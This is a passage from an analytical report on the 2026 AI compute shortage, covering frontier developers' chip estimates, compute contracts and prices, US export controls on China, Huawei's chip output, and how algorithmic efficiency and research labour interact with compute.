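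The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's own figures for the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling, allowed for a delay between sale and installation, and divided the power by what each type of chip needs (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). The result was 1.74 million H100-equivalents (H100e). A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave a similar figure of 1.64 million.

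The world total is less certain, because nobody knows how many of the chips sold are running. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were working and OpenAI had 11 per cent of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were working and OpenAI had between 14 and 15 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated the figures for all five developers in September.

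| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the world's working compute if installation takes three months but 51 per cent if it takes six. The share is therefore probably, but not certainly, under half. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because the researchers had to guess how much of each parent company's computing goes to frontier AI. The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity,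 although Anthropic's reported cloud bill, 42 per cent of OpenAI's, suggests an even larger gap than the memo does.

### How long they can outgrow the world

In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI used these rates to illustrate how quickly the leaders could use up their headroom. Suppose two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's compute. If theirs quadruples every year while the total triples, their share after t years is

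20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. The table also shows how much of each year's new compute the two would have to obtain, and how fast everyone else's compute could grow.

| Year | Leaders' share of all compute | Leaders' share of new compute | Growth of everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 2.6 times |
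| 3 | 47% | 53% | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | 1.3 times |

The same rates could not continue for a sixth year, because the two companies would need more compute than the world had. From then on, a limit on chip production would constrain them directly.

The result is sensitive to how fast the world's stock of AI computing power grows. If sales keep growing about 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to the same rate. If the stock grew at that rate from the start, the leaders' share would reach 82 per cent in three years, by the end of 2028. Other large developers also want more chips, which would use up the spare supply even sooner.

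The leaders seem to be on roughly this path. Forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, so together they would add 7 to 9 gigawatts in a year. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a note on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The two companies would then account for 22 to 29 per cent of the power capacity added in 2026, close to the 30 per cent in the table's first year. Patel expects their share of additions to reach half by the end of 2027, about a year ahead of the table.

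OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for much of their computing with revenue from sales. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) calculated in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

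### A slowdown, not a wall

Once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of the industry's compute, they can keep quadrupling their own only if the industry's total quadruples too. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. Spending could already be around $1 trillion in 2027, so Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

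Progress would not stop if spending levelled off. Each year's purchases would still add to the world's stock of computing power, and the same money buys about 30 per cent more computing power every year. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year and spending then stays flat. If no chips wear out, the stock grows by 87 per cent in the first year, 60 per cent in the second and 49 per cent in the third. It is then about four and a half times as large, compared with 27 times if it had kept tripling every year. Developers could also keep doing research and training new models on the chips they already have.

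### Paying for scarce chips

Rising rental prices for AI chips are good evidence of a shortage, because chips normally get cheaper as better ones appear. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. But between the start of 2026 and May, rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

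Compute at short notice was still expensive in the third quarter. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic had "scrambled" for capacity because it hadn't expected so much demand for its coding and office tools. The company's filing for a stock market listing shows $5 billion of short-term compute in that quarter alone, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic says this costs significantly more than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. Its spending on compute rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The shortage caused only part of the loss, because the quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

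Developers avoid these prices by committing years ahead. In August Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay the cloud company Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts (Kobie, 2026, *Reports*). If the site used Nvidia's GB200 chips, the price would be roughly $1.50 to $2.20 per H100e-hour. By November Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, totalled $900.9 billion and ran until 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion by 2030 and plans to have 30 gigawatts by then (龙, 2026, *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, relaying reporting by The Information).

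A customer can also secure a place in the queue by paying in advance, but Anthropic mostly offers a promise to pay. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Such promises let the owners of data centres borrow to build them (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Sometimes a supplier also lends its own credit, as Broadcom is doing by backing a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

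Long contracts are risky for the buyer. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but its own bills are fixed. Anthropic may also not receive everything it has ordered. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that about $213.8 billion of the commitments can still fall through, for example if a supplier fails to get financing or a permit. Only 2 per cent of that sum is due before October 2027, so a shortage of credit would mainly affect later growth. This fits Hutcheson's (2026) view in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

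Designing its own chips frees a company from depending on Nvidia. Google has its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips, and Anthropic rents both. Anthropic's software assigns each job to whichever type of chip suits it, so the company can buy from more suppliers than a developer tied to Nvidia. But in-house designs add little to the total supply because they need the same scarce memory and packaging. Even Google is short of capacity, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in February was the question that most worried the company's leaders, in remarks collected by the investor Tunguz.

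### Renting from a rival

Five large technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Several compete with the developers who rent from them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first and could learn about its plans from the computing it orders. All three have invested in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to keep it supplied.

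In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2 from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Colossus 1 has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, which is a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and about half of what xAI had. The deal required no new chips, but it moved a large amount of computing from the smallest of the five developers to one of the leaders.

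Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If Anthropic received only Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, more than twice the 2024 rental price. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects it still includes a large premium.

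By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had expanded their arrangement to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. That is almost as much as Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter. Either side can still leave with 90 days' notice, but *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the earliest date for giving notice had moved from about August 2026 to January 2027. Elon Musk of SpaceX said in May that the company had asked for the short term. If SpaceX wants the chips back for its own models, Anthropic could lose a large part of its computing within months, before many of its long-term contracts begin delivering.

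### More demand than the chips can serve

Inference accounts for much of the new demand. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest chips, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

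Chips answer a request in two stages. They first process the whole request at once, at a speed limited by how fast they can do arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time, fetching the AI model's weights from memory again for every token, so memory speed is usually the limit. Operators process requests from hundreds of users together so that each fetch serves all of them. Longer requests need more arithmetic and more data for every token. After adjusting their model of this process to match 111 real test runs, the researchers estimated that the chips could write about 20 billion tokens a second if each request were 8,000 tokens long. At 128,000 tokens, a length that AI agents can easily reach on long coding jobs, the chips could write only 500 million tokens a second.

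Demand is harder to estimate. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The researchers found that the number of tokens providers process was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing only 3.4-fold a year. For short requests, capacity was five times the highest demand estimate, so at those rates demand would catch up in about eighteen months. For very long requests, demand may already have exceeded capacity.

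The tenfold growth in tokens probably overstates the pressure on computing supply. Providers did process the extra tokens, so either they had chips to spare or each token needed much less computing than before, for instance because smaller models produced a larger share. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models produced the tokens. Capacity for agents' long jobs has also grown faster than the researchers assumed, by a factor of 4.6 in a year according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Demand still appears to be growing faster than supply, but the gap is smaller than the first estimate suggested.

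### What the companies give up

Customers notice the shortage first. Anthropic lowered subscribers' usage limits at busy times and rewarded them for working at quieter ones. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an interview with the compute researcher Lennart Heim, reports that developers also found third-party tools blocked. Basic subscription prices have mostly stayed the same, but companies have added more expensive plans, such as a $200 version of ChatGPT alongside the $20 one. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and to be used mainly for the most valuable work, such as programming, while everyday users get smaller models that improve quickly.

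There is less evidence that research has suffered. In 2025 xAI and Google moved compute from other work to serve a rush of users, according to Creative Strategies' *We Do Not Have Enough Compute*. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and inference that year, after giving research a larger share in 2024. But its total compute more than quadrupled between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so its researchers had far more than before, though they may have had less than they wanted.

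### Who goes short

Smaller developers and universities are in a weaker position because few can promise a supplier billions of dollars over several years. They are more likely to rent for short periods, so price rises reach them sooner. A university group with a fixed grant gets 23 per cent fewer chip-hours when rental prices rise by 30 per cent. A startup can try to raise more money, but it may be bidding against Anthropic, which was willing to pay SpaceX over a billion dollars a month.

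The smaller cloud companies that serve many of these customers may also struggle. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue, and predicted that many of the more than 200 small AI cloud companies would fail or merge. He is not a neutral observer, because SpaceX competes with them for tenants. But Anthropic also warns investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing.

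Buyers of ordinary electronics compete for some of the same parts. Alderson reports in *Is the AI Compute Crunch Here?* that the price of a desktop memory kit rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

The other users of AI chips have not necessarily lost any computing. In Epoch AI's illustration, their compute more than doubles in each of the first four years, even as the leaders take most of the new chips. Its growth slows sharply only in the fifth year, when the leaders need almost all the chips the factories make.

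## Does the shortage bind China more than the United States?

The shortage of AI chips is much worse in China than in the United States. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and could probably use about an eighth of it if chips rented abroad are included. Yet their best models are only about four to ten months behind the leading American ones. Part of the shortage is the Chinese government's choice. In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia chips, of a type that the United States allows China to buy, were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not let them in.

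### What the United States controls

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. It added rules on advanced chips and some of the machines that make them in October 2023, October 2024 and December 2024, according to the law firm King & Spalding. HBM is also on the control list, and ASML has never had permission to sell EUV machines to China. China therefore has trouble buying both the best chips and the memory and machines it would need to make its own.

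In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls within the Commerce Department, relaxed its rules on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case, where before they refused nearly all of them. The limit for this review is a total processing performance of 21,000, calculated by multiplying a chip's arithmetic speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800.

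The export conditions give American buyers priority. An exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that could make equally advanced chips for American customers. China can also receive at most half as many of each chip as American customers have received. When factories can't meet everyone's demand, these conditions shift the shortage to China.

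In practice, China restricted H200 sales more tightly than the United States did. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and the bureau's head pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But China restricted the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies got only about 10,000 chips each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why. An H200 does arithmetic at the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have about a third of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of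 2025.

Washington then tightened the rules on rented chips. A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, for example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China a significant amount of compute. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s would reach it, far fewer than a frontier developer needs.

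Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American. And it makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to have advanced chips made in a third country. However, officials will judge data-centre licence applications case by case, and systems that choose which posts and products users see are exempt. A company could try to pass off other work as exempt, so enforcement will matter as much as the threshold.

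### How much compute China can use

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100e of compute, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of this compute comes from Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. Legal imports and smuggling contribute smaller but still significant amounts.

Estimates of the separate parts vary even more. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. Each of the biggest American cloud companies owned more, and China's share had been falling. For rented chips, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a forecast from the South China Morning Post of about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *How much US compute is China renting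 from the cloud?* gives only outer bounds, because American cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

| What the estimate covers | H100e | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| All compute available to Chinese companies | 1.8 to 4.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Chips that Chinese companies owned, end of 2025 | About 1 million | Epoch AI |
| Chips rented abroad, 2026 | About 1 million | South China Morning Post, via ServerNews |
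| Chips rented from American clouds, outer bounds | 0.67 to 9 million | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* |

The upper bound of 9 million is implausible because it exceeds the combined compute of the five leading frontier developers at the end of 2025, and that much capacity would hardly go unnoticed. Still, the wide range means officials drafted the November rule without knowing how much compute it would cut off. If the forecast of 1 million is right and regulators refuse every licence, Chinese companies could lose about a third of their compute.

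Smuggling is even harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even the top of that range is small compared with the number American companies buy, but a few tens of thousands of good chips would be enough to train a competitive model.

### What Huawei can make

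Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and the Shanghai chipmaker SMIC manufactures most of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei makes fewer chips, and each one is slower.

A lack of EUV machines holds SMIC back. It has to print its finest layers with older equipment, often running a wafer through several times to do what an EUV machine does in one pass. Each extra pass takes up machine time and may add a defect. If only 40 per cent of the dies work, a fab needs twice as many wafers as it would at 80 per cent to produce the same number of working dies.

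Memory is probably a tighter limit. China seems to produce logic dies in quantity but doesn't have enough HBM to turn them all into finished chips, and the foreign HBM that its companies reportedly stockpiled can be used only once. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's largest DRAM maker, is trying to produce HBM. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, and at perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. In that case, if Nvidia's output kept growing 2.5 times a year, Huawei's would grow by only about 25 per cent a year.

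Huawei looks much stronger when measured by chips shipped than by computing power. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites figures from the market research firm IDC showing that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 86 per cent more than a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, a fall of 44 per cent. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reported that Chinese designers had more than half of the market by July. But even if every Huawei chip were as fast as an H100, which is generous, a full year of shipments at the first-half rate would add about 1.1 million H100e, less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

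### Electricity and minerals

China has far more room to expand its electricity supply. It added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 51. Much of the Chinese total is solar and wind power, so the difference in firm capacity is smaller. Even so, a Chinese developer is much less likely than an American one to end up with chips it can't power.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how far power can make up for weak chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that the campus has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment, enough to run about 200,000 H100s. But they put Horinger's computing power at only about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the largest American site. That 7 per cent is equivalent to well under 100,000 H100s, so if the campus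 draws all that power, Huawei gets less than half as much computing from each watt as it would with H100s. Plentiful electricity makes Huawei's chips worth running, but it doesn't help the company make more of them. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

China also dominates the refining of several minerals used in chips, magnets and batteries. On the index that Akimitsu uses, where a monopoly scores 10,000, gallium production scores close to 9,800 and rare-earth processing 8,100. If one country accounts for nearly all of the score, those numbers correspond to shares of about 99 and 90 per cent. Gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ore, which is found in many countries, so China dominates because it built the plants. Other countries could build them too, but that would take years.

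There is little evidence that a lack of minerals has slowed American AI so far. The minerals mainly give China bargaining power, since it can threaten to withhold them if the chip controls become too strict. A summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect, produced no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs will test the truce between the two countries.

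### The gap in models

Chinese developers are much closer to American ones in model performance than in compute. Most of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese, while the leading American developers keep their best models closed. So the lag of open models behind closed ones is a reasonable, though imperfect, measure of China's lag behind the United States. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests.

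Four months may be an underestimate of the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models closely, also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

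Other measures give an even smaller gap. The website *US vs China* cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 in early 2023. However, these are differences in test scores, which bunch together as models approach the top of a test. At the other extreme, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter commentary, put the American lead at nine months in late November, up from a range of three to six months. The November restrictions were less than two weeks old at the time, too recent to have affected any finished model.

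The lag in models has changed less than the supply of chips might suggest. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. China's compute, by contrast, is about two years behind. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate everyone else reached China's 2.8 million H100e in early 2024. Lambert is surprised that the difference in compute hasn't given closed models a growing lead.

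### Have the controls worked?

Supporters of the controls, including Amodei, argue that they preserve an American lead and buy time to use it. The compute figures support this argument, since China's share of the chips has fallen and Huawei's output looks likely to fall further behind Nvidia's. The effect on models is much less clear, because nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. They might have caught up completely, in which case the controls account for the American lead of a few months.

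The shortage may also harm service to customers more than scores on model tests, because a developer can put most of its chips into one strong model and have too few left to serve users. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. Low prices and weaker demand for paid software in China probably explain some of that gap. But revenue pays for the next generation of chips, so a persistent gap would make it harder to catch up. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert says closed developers could pull ahead in training on user feedback. A company needs enough chips to serve many users before it can train this way.

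Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, argued for years that they would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, though he had a financial interest in selling chips there. He was largely right about market share. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while the makers of other kinds of AI processors, nearly all of them Chinese, shipped about 450,000 more. But Beijing's refusal to let in the H200s contributed to this shift, and China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. Larger sales have also not yet made China self-sufficient, since Huawei still lacks memory and modern machines.

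The critics also claim that scarcity rewards efficient methods. The narrow gap between Chinese and American models fits this claim, and DeepSeek did work hard to get more out of weaker chips. But Chinese developers also rent American chips and train on the outputs of American models, which could also help explain the narrow gap. American developers have reasons to be efficient too, since they can use any computing they save to serve other customers.

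In 1914, during the First World War, a British blockade similarly cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. Germany used the nitrate to make its explosives and much of its fertiliser, and its stocks might have run out in 1915. But the chemical company BASF had opened a factory at Oppau in 1913 that made ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and during 1915 it learned to turn the ammonia into nitric acid for explosives on a large scale. A much bigger plant at Leuna followed in 1917. Germany never ran out of shells for lack of nitrate, but farmers went short of fertiliser, which reduced harvests and contributed to hunger. Germany was able to replace the nitrate it needed for explosives in about a year because a working process already existed. China has no comparable replacement for EUV machines in commercial production, so replacing them will probably take much longer.

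### A short race or a long one

As in the world wars, a short race favours whoever has more resources now, in this case chips, while a long one favours whoever can expand its industry faster. People who expect AI to reach a decisive threshold within a few years therefore have good reason to support strict export controls. If the race lasts decades, the controls may eventually help China by guaranteeing customers for Huawei.

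The long-race argument assumes that China's output will grow faster than America's, which isn't happening yet. Suppose Huawei starts with one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's yearly output, and the two grow by factors of h and n a year. The time until they are equal is

t = ln 25 / ln(h/n)

| Huawei's yearly growth | Nvidia's yearly growth | Years until yearly output is equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.5 times | Never |
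| 3 times | 2.5 times | 18 |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 6 |
| 4 times | 1.7 times | 4 |

The first row shows Epoch AI's projection without foreign memory. The second is more generous to Huawei, combining the 86 per cent rise in its shipments with chips that improve 1.6-fold a year, the industry's long-run rate. Even then, Huawei would need about 18 years to match Nvidia's yearly output, and longer to match its accumulated stock of chips.

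China's hopes rest mostly on the last two rows, where American growth slows. That could happen around 2028 to 2030 if EUV machines or electricity become the limit. China would still have spare power, but it would benefit only if it had solved its problems with memory and chipmaking machines by then. Other Chinese chip designers would help, though they need the same memory and many of the same factories.

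Beijing's refusal to let in Nvidia's H200s makes more sense if it expects a long race. ChinaTalk estimates that the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would increase China's compute by about a fifth. But Huawei would lose orders to them while it is learning to make better chips. Washington has been less consistent. In January it approved sales, a policy suited to a long race because it could have kept Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, but in November it moved to stop them renting Nvidia chips abroad, which makes more sense in a short race.

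## Can better algorithms make up for scarce chips?

Better algorithms have improved AI models more than extra chips have in recent years, but researchers need chips to find better algorithms. A developer can now reach a given level of ability with about a sixth of the training compute it would have needed a year earlier. Whether that progress could continue during a shortage depends on how far research labour, including work done by AI, can replace computing. There is little evidence on this. The most detailed study, of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but analysts disagree about how much of the increase came from AI rather than extra chips.

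### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If it rises sixfold in a year, a training run that occupied 60,000 chips needs 10,000 the next year. The gains come from better network designs, training methods and data.

Efficiency is hard to measure because tests of AI models wear out. A new model scores close to 100 per cent on an old test and an old model scores close to zero on a new one, so researchers can seldom compare the two directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got around this by placing models and tests on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

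score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit better scores 73 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then used data on training compute to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better software. Better software alone cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year.

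An earlier study of pre-training alone, covering 2012 to 2023, put the gain at about threefold. Both figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic" a slightly misleading name.

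Companies that are catching up seem to save much more compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far, and estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a result that took 100,000 chips one year would take between about 1,700 and 6,300 the next. But a reader objects in a comment that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of the estimated saving. Their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. The higher figures are therefore better evidence of how quickly a follower can match a wasteful leader than of how quickly the best methods improve.

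### Small training runs and large research budgets

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has given the clearest account of what this means inside a leading developer. Algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been too high. (Some regulations use 10^26 as a threshold, so they would miss these models if they relied on training compute alone.)

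An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, which is typical, it needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 29 days. The 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could do it in two and a half days. So the training runs behind most of its new models can use only a small part of its computing. Serving customers and doing research take up much of the rest. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

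### Why research needs chips

Researchers need chips to find better algorithms, because they can't tell whether an idea will improve a model until they test it, and most ideas fail. They usually train one small model with the change and another without it, compare the two, and repeat the test at a larger size if the result looks good. For a training run of 10^26 operations, an experiment at 1 per cent of full scale takes 10^24, so a hundred such experiments use as much compute as the run itself.

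Some methods also help only at large scale. The best-known example is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. It replaced an older design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage grows as models get larger. The same may be true of researchers' 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The error had lasted for years, probably in part because it did little harm until training runs became huge. A developer with few chips could test a method like these, see almost no benefit and drop it.

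Companies with little compute have trouble making the discoveries that would let them manage with less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that the two Chinese companies find it harder to run experiments, however efficient their models are.

Efficiency gains also multiply the effective compute of whatever chips a developer already has. If two rivals use equally good methods and one has ten times as many chips, it will still have ten times the effective compute after both become six times as efficient.

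### Labour against compute

Economists would describe AI research as production with two inputs, labour and compute. One simple version comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress is how fast software improves, and all three quantities equal 1 at the start. Labour includes any help from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) strictly defines a fourfold speed-up. The company would be just as happy to lose its AI tools if every employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as writing code.

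With this formula, quadrupling labour alone multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Quadrupling both labour and compute multiplies it by 4. So extra labour always helps, but a developer that can't get more chips gains much less from it.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, labour can replace compute fairly well. Below 1, each is of little use without the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

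progress = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/compute)

Four times the labour now gives only 1.7 times the progress. As labour grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and progress approaches 1/0.45, or about 2.2 times. No number of AI researchers could exceed that limit without more chips.

| Labour, with compute fixed | Progress if elasticity is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
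| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 12.6 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | No limit | No limit |

The elasticity hardly matters while AI merely doubles researchers' output. It matters enormously once AI does most of the work.

### Why the estimates conflict

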